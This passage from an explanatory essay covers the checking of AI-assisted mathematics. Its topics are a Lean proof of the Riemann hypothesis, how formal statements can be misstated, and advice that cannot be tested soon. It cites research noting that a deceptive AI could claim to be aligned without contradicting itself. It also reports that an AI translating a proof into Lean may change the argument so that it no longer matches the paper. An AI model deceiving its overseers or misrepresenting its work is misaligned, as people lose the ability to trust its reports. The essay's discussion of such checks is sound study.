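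### A proof that nobody had to follow

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel accepts or rejects each step.

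In November 2026, this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

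Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take almost a year and a half.

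The following day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, three of them done mainly by computers. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One kernel took less than half an hour, according to a log by Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Using several kernels matters because any one of them can contain a bug, as Lean's once did.

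The proof is right even though nobody could explain it from beginning to end, whereas in teach-back a patient can understand and repeat a dose that is wrong. Torres cites a prediction in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. Accepting such a proof requires understanding only the statement it proves.

Some mathematicians want to understand a proof themselves, even after software has verified it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Most people who accept the Riemann proof have not run the code. They rely on many separate checkers, not on the AI that helped to write the proof, and anyone with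 a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks.

### Making sure the statement is right

The remaining check on the Riemann proof was for people to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and experts had already examined the version in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

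Even a short statement can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

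An error that makes a statement false would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) builds an example of such an error from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (20, for example, is 7 + 13).

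The trick works because Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. For the number 20, the altered statement in effect requires only that the sum of two primes minus 20 is 0, not that the primes add up to 20. The primes 3 and 3 qualify because 6 − 20 counts as 0, and they also qualify for every larger even number. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. But 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, the number 6.

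Buzzard reports a simpler mismatch in a large collection of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked it.

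Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The definitions are far shorter than the full proof, but an error in one could change what the theorem means.

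A Lean proof of the right statement doesn't show that an accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to make it work. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even if the two proofs differ. But a reader who wants to learn the argument from the paper can't assume that a computer has checked its steps.

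### Advice that nobody can test soon

Much of the advice people want has no source, test or proof to settle it. A doctor who prescribes a blood pressure drug hopes to prevent a stroke in ten or twenty years. The doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure next month, but that only stands in for the result that matters. Even if the patient never has a stroke, nobody will know whether they would have had one without the drug. Large trials can show what happens on average, but a person asking whether to change careers or move to another country has no trial to consult.

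Advice on contested questions is even harder to check, because people disagree about what counts as a right answer. Suppose an AI advises a government to build nuclear power stations. Officials can check its figures for construction costs and past accidents, but they can't look up how much weight to give a small risk of a serious accident.

Recchia and colleagues ask whether a powerful AI is aligned with what people want. If the AI says it is, the people judging this claim may already lean towards believing it, because the AI is right about so much else and because their employer would prefer that answer. Questioning the AI may not help, because a system that was good at deceiving people might not contradict itself.

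The officials could still test parts of such advice by asking the AI what it expects to happen within a year, writing down the predictions and comparing them with events. This works best if people who disagree with the advice expect something different, since a prediction that both sides share can't help to decide who is right. The officials could also check how the AI's earlier advice on similar questions turned out, though accurate one-year forecasts may be weak evidence of good judgement over thirty years.

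Partial checks carry the same risk as the freelancers' research. An official who confirms ten figures in a report on nuclear power may become more confident in its recommendation, even if an opponent of nuclear power would accept all ten figures.
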